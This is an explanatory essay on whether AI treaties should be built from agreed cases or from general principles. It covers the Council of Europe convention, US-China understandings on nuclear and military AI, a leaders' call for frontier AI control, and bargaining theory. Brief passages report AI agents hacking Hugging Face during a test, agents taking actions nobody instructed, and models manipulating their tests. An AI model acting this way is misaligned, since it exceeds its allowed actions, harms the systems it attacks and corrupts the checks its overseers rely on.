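# Should AI treaties be built from agreed cases or from a general principle?

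## What are the two ways of building a treaty?

A treaty on artificial intelligence is a written agreement in which states accept legally binding rules about the development or use of AI systems. States can draft one in two ways. In case-first drafting, they start with agreed cases, which are specific acts, systems or situations for which all the negotiating states accept the same rule. They write rules for those cases and add more as agreement spreads. In principle-first drafting, they agree on a general aim or duty and derive the specific rules from it later. States have already tried both methods in treaties on weapons, the ozone layer, the climate and the sea.

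### One worry, four drafts

Suppose a group of states fears that a government might let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They may find it easier to agree on this than on most AI questions. The United States and China endorsed human control over that decision in 2024, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raises the possibility that AI in the nuclear domain offers more potential for cooperation than other AI topics or other nuclear ones.

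The negotiators could put their worry into law in at least four ways. The wordings are illustrations and come from no real proposal.

- The launch ban: "No party shall allow an AI system to decide to launch a nuclear weapon." The treaty contains one agreed case and nothing else.
- The control duty: "Each party shall keep AI systems within its jurisdiction under human control." The treaty contains a principle, with no mention of nuclear weapons.
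- The framework version: one treaty contains the control duty and sets up a permanent body to develop it. A separate treaty, attached to that one, contains the launch ban.
- The hybrid version: a single treaty has the launch ban in one article and the control duty in another.

A treaty that bans AI from launching weapons would still allow a government to install a system that advises an officer to fire and gives him two minutes to object, because the officer makes the decision. A treaty that requires human control of AI might forbid that arrangement, and it would also apply to AI in power grids or hospitals. But a government accused of breaking it could argue that "human control" means something looser than its accuser thinks.

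The drafts also differ in what a state must accept to join. A government that wants the launch ban and distrusts the wider duty can sign the first draft, but it would have to accept both in the hybrid version. It would usually have to accept both in the framework version too, because, as Villalobos and Maas point out in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, most attached treaties are open only to states that have joined the parent treaty. A government that wants the duty without the ban can join the parent treaty without joining the attached one.

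### Framework conventions and their alternatives

The framework version starts with a framework convention, a binding treaty that sets general duties and creates standing institutions. Its makers expect to fill it in with later treaties called protocols, each of which adds specific duties for the states that join it. (Diplomats also use "protocol" for other instruments, including ones that only amend an old treaty.) In the standard example, from environmental law, states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in 1985 and, under it, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances in 1987.

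A framework convention normally opens with objectives, both for itself and for the whole family of treaties that may grow from it. It then sets out general commitments, often to "take measures" or to develop policies towards those objectives. Villalobos and Maas stress that these commitments, however vague, bind the parties as soon as the convention is in force. A state that did nothing about human control would therefore breach the control duty even if no protocol ever followed, though it would be much harder to prove a breach by a state that did a little.

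The remaining part creates the standing institutions. The main one is usually a conference of the parties, a recurring meeting at which every member state has a seat. According to *Conferences of the Parties beyond International Environmental Law*, these conferences fall between a formal international organisation and a one-off diplomatic gathering. A secretariat administers them, and they often have technical committees. In the framework version of the nuclear example, states would negotiate the launch protocol at the conference, and perhaps later a protocol on a quite different use of AI.

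National legislation can fill in the detail as well as protocols, according to a definition that Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) quotes. Each government would then write its own rules on human control within the limits of the general duty, and these could differ a good deal from country to country.

In the piecemeal approach, states conclude separate treaties on separate problems, with no common treaty connecting them. A launch ban this year and a treaty on AI-assisted cyberattacks five years later would be piecemeal if they had no legal connection. Villalobos and Maas add that such a treaty addresses one part of a larger problem as it stands when states negotiate, and creates no mechanism for later agreements.

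A hybrid treaty has detailed duties where states agree and general duties where they do not yet agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, has detailed rules on moving waste across borders, but its negotiators left the question of who pays for damage to a later protocol. A hybrid treaty may therefore have protocols, as an ordinary framework convention does, but its main text includes some of the detailed rules from the start.

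### Three choices that are easy to confuse

People arguing about "cases or principles" may disagree about what states should negotiate first, whether states' duties should be specific or general, or whether the rules should be in one treaty system or several. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A finished treaty often doesn't show the order in which its parts were negotiated. The hybrid version reads the same whether diplomats settled the launch ban or the control duty first. Even a framework convention need not come before its protocols. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, describes the detailed rules as left to parallel or subsequent agreements, so states could open the parent treaty and the launch protocol for signature on the same day. They could also finish the launch text first and build the parent treaty around it. Both methods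 can also proceed step by step. Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describe the framework-and-protocol approach as incremental, and it usually starts with general provisions.

How specific a treaty duty is depends on its wording. The most specific kind is a red line, a particular AI use or behaviour that states prohibit outright. The launch ban is one. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), above which a rule applies. It doesn't name a use of AI, but it is still specific because anyone who knows how much computation went into a model can tell whether the rule covers it. The least specific kind is a general clause, which covers everything that meets a stated test, whether or not the drafters foresaw it.

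A treaty on a narrow subject can still contain a general clause. States could conclude a treaty about nuclear weapons only and write in it: "No party shall use any automated process, of whatever design, that takes the decision to use a nuclear weapon away from a human being." This clause would cover a launch system built on a technique that nobody has yet invented. The launch ban might not cover such a system if its drafters had tied the term "AI system" to the technology of their own day. A treaty could also cover all of AI and consist only of a list of twenty red lines.

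States that begin with a principle may still end up with several treaty systems. They might agree in a joint statement that humans must control AI, then write specific, separate treaties on nuclear launch and medical devices, with different members and no shared parent treaty. States that begin with the nuclear launch ban may instead keep a single treaty and amend it each time they agree on a new case.

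### How a treaty comes to bind

All of these designs go through the same legal steps, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out in order. Most of the rules for these steps come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980.

After states negotiate a treaty's text, adoption fixes its form and content. Adoption generally requires the consent of all the states taking part, but a conference that states have called specially to make the treaty can adopt the text by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If states negotiate inside an international organisation, a representative body of that organisation usually adopts the text by resolution. Adoption does not yet oblige anyone to obey the text.

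States then sign the treaty. If the treaty is subject to ratification, signing signals that a state intends to continue the process but does not make it a party. Signing creates only a limited obligation to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A government that signed the launch ban and then connected an AI system to its missiles before ratifying would find it hard to reconcile that with its signature.

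A state becomes bound by a treaty through ratification, its formal act of consent under international law. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to get any approval its constitution requires and to pass the domestic laws it needs. States that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, become binding on signature, without ratification.

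A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for it to enter into force. The text normally states the condition, commonly a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes a further delay. Negotiators can also require ratification by certain kinds of state. If the launch ban needed any fifty ratifications, fifty countries without nuclear weapons could bring it into force without restraining a single arsenal. But if every nuclear-armed state had to ratify, any one of them could block it permanently. Once in force, the treaty binds only its parties, the states that have consented to it.

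A state may also try to join with a reservation, a declaration that excludes or changes certain provisions for that state alone. The treaty may forbid reservations, and any reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. In the hybrid version, a state that disliked the control duty could attempt a reservation against it, and the other parties could object.

A protocol has to go through these steps again. The legal literature is divided on whether framework conventions are quicker to build. According to the United Nations guide, protocols simplify and speed up treaty-making. Matz-Lück argues that framework conventions and protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties and are not in themselves easier to negotiate than other agreements. The record of past conventions is more relevant to this question than the definitions are, but it is mixed.

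### Treaties and political declarations

States can also publish any of the four drafts as a political declaration. The wording might be almost identical to a treaty's, and the governments might mean it sincerely, but it would not create a legal duty. A government that broke the declaration could still lose trust or reputation.

Whether a document is legally binding depends on whether the states intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development stated aspirations, while the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on the future of Hong Kong is a treaty. Intention can be hard to establish, and a text that began as a declaration may later acquire force as customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. The United Nations guide gives the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

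A recent declaration is a clearer example of a principle agreed without any specific rule. In November 2026 the leaders of China, the United States and Russia met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, reported that the three announced no arms-control commitments and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no time frame for it.

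### Flexibility and coherence

Arguments about treaty design often concern two qualities. The first is flexibility, the ease with which parties can change, suspend or end a treaty's duties as circumstances change. Unless the text sets another procedure, an amendment needs the consent of all the parties, so a treaty with many members is hard to change by default. Drafters can make it more flexible by including an easier amendment rule or an end date. In the random sample of UN-registered agreements that Koremenos examines in *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), the typical agreement has a finite duration. A launch ban, for example, could run for ten years, after which the parties would renew it, rewrite it or let it lapse.

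Writers on framework conventions often use "flexible" in a different sense. *From public health to international law*, a paper on possible tobacco protocols, calls the approach flexible because states need not resolve every issue in a single document. That makes a treaty easier to conclude, but it does not make the treaty's duties easier to change later. States may find a framework convention simple to add to but very hard to amend.

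Coherence is the degree to which rules on related matters use the same definitions and do not conflict. Two piecemeal treaties, one on nuclear launch and one on armed drones, might define "human control" differently. The launch treaty might mean that a person takes the final decision, and the drone treaty that a person can switch the machine off. A state that belongs to both and builds a nuclear-armed drone with an off switch would satisfy the drone treaty's definition but might violate the launch treaty's. A parent treaty could supply a single definition for both, but as Villalobos and Maas note, the rules can still diverge if states ratify different protocols and attach different reservations to them.

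## How have governments approached AI agreements so far?

Governments have tried both methods on AI since 2024. The Council of Europe and its partners wrote a treaty of general principles. The United States and China announced understandings about particular dangers but wrote down very little of them. In September 2026, another group of leaders published a general principle with a list of requests. Talks on autonomous weapons have continued at the United Nations, and campaigners have proposed red lines and draft treaties.

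### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. It describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. A committee began studying whether such a treaty was feasible in 2019, and its successor took over in 2022 and drafted the text. Several non-members took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia.

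The convention has one broad aim, that activities involving AI should be fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Seven principles follow from it:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation.

Some of the duties are more concrete. People affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to challenge a decision, and have an authority to complain to. They must also be told when they are dealing with a machine. Governments must repeatedly assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and act on what they find. But the convention does not list systems that every party must ban. Each government decides whether to introduce its own bans or moratoria, so one country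 could prohibit a use of AI that its neighbour permits, and both might be complying.

The treaty covers public authorities and the companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's duties directly or take other measures that fulfil the treaty's purpose. Governments have already chosen differently, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The European Union will apply the principles and obligations through its 2024 AI Act.

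If a private bank used an AI system to refuse loans, the convention's duties on transparency and complaints would extend to the bank in Norway. Ukraine's government would also have to address the system's risks, but it could choose how.

The convention has wide exceptions. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence, so it does not apply to an AI system that launches nuclear weapons. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

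By late October 2026, twenty states and the European Union had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member, so three member states and one other signatory still had to ratify. The convention also has a three-month waiting period after the fifth ratification, so it could not have entered into force by December 2026.

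### Broad wording and its defenders

Critics of the convention argue that its wording is too broad to enforce. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh makes a version of this criticism, reported by the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, when he calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. By signing, a government can present itself as a supporter of the first binding AI treaty without having to make detailed changes at home, because the text is loose.

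Part of that complaint would disappear if the convention entered into force, because its institutions would then start work. Its principles would remain vague for a while. For example, if a welfare agency's AI system wrongly stopped one payment in fifty, the government could still call the system reliable, because the principle of reliability doesn't specify an acceptable error rate.

The convention's Conference of the Parties would review how far governments were carrying it out. Portfolio notes that this body would interpret the text and could develop shared expectations over time, though it would not be a court or a sanctioning authority. Portfolio gives this interpretive role as a possible reason governments hesitate to ratify. A government that is comfortable with a vague duty today may be less comfortable with a committee that will gradually make it precise.

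Defenders reply that looser duties kept more states in, and some evidence supports them. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal and institutional system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. The list of signatories also fits the argument, since it includes the United States, Britain, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, and the choice over private companies meant they did not have to agree on one way of regulating business.

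Still, Filkov's praise for flexibility does not show that he would have rejected a stricter text. The reply also explains signatures better than ratifications. Even with that flexibility, North Macedonia planned a legal analysis and changes to its domestic law before it would ratify. Portfolio mentions similar ordinary obstacles elsewhere, such as parliamentary votes and consultations between ministries, so the delay does not prove that governments signed insincerely. The United States also faces a political obstacle. It signed under President Joe Biden, but VOA reports that President Donald Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

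### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, began with a much smaller subject. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over nuclear launch decisions. This is about as close as diplomacy on AI has come to a pure agreed case. It was only a political statement, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's systems.

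Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. In a fact sheet published afterwards and quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a direct channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The next exchange in that dialogue was due by November.

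The leaders came to the summit with different aims. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House of always keeping AI development under human control, which is a general principle. Neither leader had to change his position to accept a channel for incidents, because it added no rule about what anyone may build.

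US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

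### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), contain more than one rule. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He later said that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

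If an AI system chose the target of a single drone strike with no person involved, the strike would break a rule about any military decision, but whether it would break a rule about major actions depends on what counts as major. Bessent didn't say how much a person must do to be "involved", so a brief chance to object might be enough.

No published text resolves this, since according to VOA the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His statement is broader than Bessent's and does not mention military decisions, and the account presents it as Xi's view of what the countries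 should do.

The two governments did record an agreement to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin the same day was about nuclear war and nuclear risks.

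The evidence for the understanding on military decisions is Bessent's account. He may well have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often settle things orally before officials write them down. But until officials write this understanding down, either government could adopt a narrower version of the rule without contradicting anything it has published.

Trump also promised reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The promise was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. A US rule that further restricted China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the leaders met. Bessent insisted that competition over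 AI would not affect the military understanding.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Officials drafting a treaty from cases could respond by taking a specific situation, such as a false warning of a missile attack, and agreeing on which decisions a person must make in it.

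At the start of December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again mid-month, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's report links that meeting to tariffs and mentions no planned AI text.

### An incident channel without a definition of "incident"

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the September announcement did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

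A channel can still be useful without a definition, because neither government needs one to make a call it already wants to make. If AI agents attacked a Chinese power company from servers in the United States, Beijing could ask whether Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington could answer that a company had lost control of a test. Or Washington could call before the agents reached China. Bessent said the purpose was to prevent a misunderstanding, and for that it may be enough that somebody answers and the other side believes the answer.

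The difficulty comes when a government would rather keep quiet about an incident. *Statement* (Aguirre 2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. If the channel had existed then, Washington could have treated the hack as a matter between two companies. Beijing could have objected that it should have been warned, because agents able to break into one firm's systems might break into a Chinese firm's next. The phrase "SI incidents" fits both positions, so Washington could have stayed silent without breaking any rule.

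On 16 October, three American agencies followed with voluntary practices for domestic use. The practices, summarised in Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), cover incidents during training and evaluation in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. If the two governments used that description for their channel, the Hugging Face hack would probably qualify.

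Other dangerous events would fall outside this test. A model that attacked a hospital because a criminal group told it to would be following its instructions. Bessent worries about this kind of event too, since he has spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. The test would also exclude a military system that misreads radar data and recommends a strike, because making recommendations is its normal job. The two governments would have to add such cases separately or adopt a broader definition.

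Any definition is also limited because a government can only pass on what it knows, and it often depends on companies to tell it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies in October to disclose incidents immediately, according to the same summary. If a company waits a week, news sent through the channel will arrive at least a week late.

The two sides could also define the term through practice. After a few real calls, they would know which events both consider serious and could list them. This would be the plainest form of case-first drafting. But it depends on the calls taking place, and while the term is undefined, a government that fears embarrassment has an easy excuse not to make them.

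### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September, a few days before the Washington summit, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal from political leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. According to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the Call at its launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

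The principle in the Call is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Its requests are more specific:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
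- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text only asks states to "explore" the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate all of that. The Call also does not define "serious safety incidents".

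Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also lists Britain, France, Japan and India as non-signatories. The governments that did not sign held different views. Trump, at the United Nations that week, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, whereas President Emmanuel Macron of France pressed for stronger controls, as Aguirre reports. The Call remained open for other leaders to endorse.

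But the absence of America and China, the two leading powers, seriously weakens a document about frontier models. Leaders in Oslo or Nairobi cannot order an American or Chinese laboratory to test a model before using it at home, but they can set conditions for selling it in their own countries. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions. He wants every country to set such conditions now and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements.

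Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, was harsher, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce the laws they already have and hold developers liable. The Council of Europe's experience supports him on the timing, since its convention was still not in force seven years after the first committee began work. But governments can do both, enforcing existing laws while they negotiate.

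The lists of supporters also suggest that governments do not always join whichever agreement binds them least. The United States, Britain and Japan signed the Council of Europe's treaty, which is meant to become law, but did not sign the Call, which is not binding. The change of president partly explains this for the United States. The treaty also exempts defence and lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, while the Call would make tests mandatory for the most advanced models, many of which come from American companies. Some governments may find a specific request harder to accept than a general duty, even when the duty is binding.

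| Instrument | Parties or supporters | Legal force | Starting point | Means of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (September 2024) | 21 signatories; only the EU had ratified by late October 2026 | Treaty, not yet in force | Principle | Review by a Conference of the Parties once in force |
| Statement on nuclear weapons decisions (November 2024) | United States and China | Political statement | Case: the decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
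| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, including the European Commission's president | Non-binding appeal | Principle: human control, followed by specific requests | None; proposes exploring an institution that could enable verification |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States and China | Political commitment in a White House fact sheet | Case: AI incidents, not yet defined | None announced |
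| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions (November 2026) | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Oral; no published text | Case: military decisions, of uncertain scope | None announced |

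## Why might states agree on cases when they cannot agree on a principle?

The United States and China did not need a shared view of AI to endorse human control over nuclear launch decisions in 2024. An American official might support that rule to keep an elected president accountable for the decision, and a Chinese official to keep the armed forces under the Communist Party's command. Legal scholars and philosophers have studied how people with different reasons come to agree on the same rule. Bargaining theorists offer a separate reason to start small, which is that rivals may keep a series of small promises when they would break one large one.

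### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) named the kind of agreement in which people accept the same result, and perhaps a narrow explanation for it, but leave the deeper principle unsettled. He was writing about legal disputes, and he argues that participants who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular. Three judges with different theories of free speech might all agree that the police should not have arrested a certain speaker, and write only as much reasoning as that case required. Sunstein values such agreements partly because they let people with different convictions show each other respect.

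Agreeing on cases appeals to governments because they can sign without giving up their own principles or endorsing a rival's. Some philosophers who favour reasoning from cases also argue that firm principles can produce gridlock, which people often escape by turning to the cases on which they agree. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp reports this argument in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, although he defends principles himself.

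Sunstein's idea can also support agreement on a general principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), he points out that people can agree on an abstract formula, such as equality under the law, while disagreeing about much else. He considers such agreements crucial to making constitutions. Two governments with different philosophies could therefore agree to either a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons or a general duty to keep AI under human control. Neither agreement would settle their reasons for signing, and the general duty would also leave open what they had promised to do.

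### The commission that agreed

The best-known example of agreement on cases comes from medicine. After well-publicised abuses of people in medical research, the United States set up a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked on its staff, later described its discussions in a passage quoted by the National Academies. The eleven commissioners usually agreed on their recommendations, even quite detailed ones, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it". The Catholics justified the recommendations with Catholic principles and the humanists with humanist ones.

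Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, a former commissioner, later defended reasoning from cases in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry means settling a hard moral question by comparing it with cases whose answers are already clear. They argued that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising plain examples of cruelty or dishonesty, which even a small child can spot. A commission might start from the clear case of a doctor who infects prisoners without telling them. It could then ask whether an experiment on prisoners who consented in return for early release was similar enough to be wrong too.

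However, Congress had also ordered the commission to identify the basic ethical principles of research. Beauchamp says that it struggled with them from 1974 to 1978. It eventually settled on respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and linked each to a practical requirement. Respect for persons, for example, required informed consent. The National Academies describe these principles as the basis of the commission's recommendations, but Toulmin remembered people agreeing first and looking for reasons afterwards. Both descriptions could be true if the principles were broad enough for a Catholic and a humanist to accept for different reasons.

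### From medicine to AI

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea to disputes among AI policy scholars rather than states. One group worried mainly about present harms such as biased algorithms, and the other about long-term dangers from much more capable systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could cooperate on particular policies when a practical problem was urgent and their underlying dispute looked unlikely to end soon. For example, one scholar might want researchers to be careful about what they publish because criminals could misuse a language model today, while another might want the same caution because of what openly developed AI could do decades from now.

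Stix and Maas also warned that such agreements can be brittle. People who have never examined their differences do not know where their agreement stops, so it may break down without warning when a new question comes up. A quick deal can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Their worst case is an agreement on a vague value, such as one that developers should ensure "responsible AI development", because the parties would have stopped arguing about principles without gaining a usable rule. They therefore recommend tying any agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

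Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a similar argument about the U.S. and Chinese governments themselves in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She expects any framework of broad shared principles to fail because the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone cause a biological catastrophe. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which development work would slow or stop when those signs appear.

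Her article is an opinion piece, and no negotiation has tested her plan. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, gives her general point some support. The two leaders agreed on one aspect of military AI, although she had listed military use among the subjects where agreement was unlikely. Her warning signs would need more work than the Shenzhen understanding did. An inspector could measure an unusual rise in computing power, but officials could argue for years about whether a model's attempts to manipulate its tests had become "increasingly sophisticated".

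### Dividing a bargain

A government that agrees on a case may still break its word. The bioethics commissioners did not face this problem, because none of them stood to lose a war or a market if another cheated. As Wagman says, restraint is rational for the United States and China only if each is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) suggested a way for rivals to build that confidence in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He imagines two parties who would each send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did the same. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, and because both can foresee this, they may never reach an agreement. Schelling's solution is to divide the million into small payments. One side pays a little, waits for the other to do the same, and then pays again. Neither risks more than one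 small payment, and both can see what they would lose by stopping.

Schelling also recommends small bargains as practice before a large one. They let each side show that it understands the long-term value of good faith, and they make the next deal easier to propose. A government that suddenly offers a major concession may look desperate, but one that has often compromised with its rival can make an offer without giving that impression.

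Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, taught a related method in the 1970s. The Harvard Crimson's *Coping With Conflict* describes a course in which his students learned to break conflicts into "bite-sized pieces" and to write "yesable propositions", Fisher's term for requests specific enough that a yes can be acted on. "You should do something about your army" did not qualify. "Keep your AI under control" would not qualify either, but "tell us which official will answer the incident line at night" would. Fisher's advice helps a negotiator get a yes, but it doesn't explain why the other side would still keep the agreement a year later. Schelling's argument is more useful for that.

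### How much future a promise needs

A short calculation shows when dividing a bargain into stages works. Suppose two governments agree to pause a risky kind of AI training for three months at a time. After each period, they check on each other and decide whether to continue.

Each period in which both governments keep the promise is worth b to each of them, and the chance that another such period follows is p. A government that cheats still gets b for that period, because its rival kept the promise, plus an extra g. The rival then finds out and cooperation ends.

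A government that always keeps its promise can expect b + pb + p²b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − p). A government that cheats at once gets b + g and nothing afterwards. Cheating therefore does not pay when:

g ≤ b × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of further periods a government can expect. The gain from cheating must not exceed the value of the future cooperation the cheater would lose. If cheating gains three times as much as one period of cooperation is worth (g = 3b), the government must expect at least three more periods, so p must be at least 0.75.

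| Chance of a further period (p) | Value of keeping the promise | Value of cheating at once, if g = 3b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single all-at-once deal) | b | 4b |
| 0.5 | 2b | 4b |
| 0.75 | 4b | 4b |
| 0.9 | 10b | 4b |

If a deal is carried out all at once, a cheater has no later period to lose, so any gain from cheating is enough to break the deal unless something outside it punishes the cheater. Dividing the deal helps even if cheating on each part is, in proportion, just as tempting as cheating on the whole. If negotiators cut it into ten equal parts, b and g both shrink to a tenth, so g is still three times b. Only p improves, because every part except the last now has another after it.

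The calculation assumes that the rival discovers every breach. If it discovers only half of them, a cheater expects to lose only half as much, and p must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. Verification therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but the weaker it is, the longer the states must expect to keep dealing with each other. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible, so she similarly aims to make cheating detectable and unattractive enough. Schelling notes that parties may have to write their bargain in terms of something observable even when they care about something else. For example, governments that fear dangerous AI capabilities may have to count chips instead.

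He applies the same reasoning to penalties. A recipient may not believe a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds, because ending it would hurt both sides. A threat to cut a little aid for each misuse is easier to believe. Likewise, a government might doubt that its rival would abandon a whole AI treaty over one late incident report, but could easily believe that the rival would withhold its own next report.

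A high p can also make an agreement harder to reach, which the table does not show. Governments that expect to live with an agreement for decades have more reason to hold out for better terms, even though a long future can make the agreement easier to keep.

### Last steps and decisive leads

Cooperation can collapse if both sides know which period is the last. Suppose the governments plan exactly ten periods. In the tenth they have no future cooperation to lose, so both cheat. Each can foresee this in the ninth, when cooperating would no longer bring any later benefit, so both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first.

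Schelling's Red Cross payments also have this flaw, since the million dollars eventually runs out. It matters less there because someone who is cheated on the final payment loses only that payment. Real governments also have other business with each other after any one agreement ends. A fixed end date is more dangerous when the last steps are the most valuable. Negotiators can reduce the danger by agreeing on a renewal well before the term expires. In a footnote on the Cold War, Schelling similarly warns that if East and West settled everything except the "ultimate issue" of territories and armaments, they might find it hard even to open talks on that.

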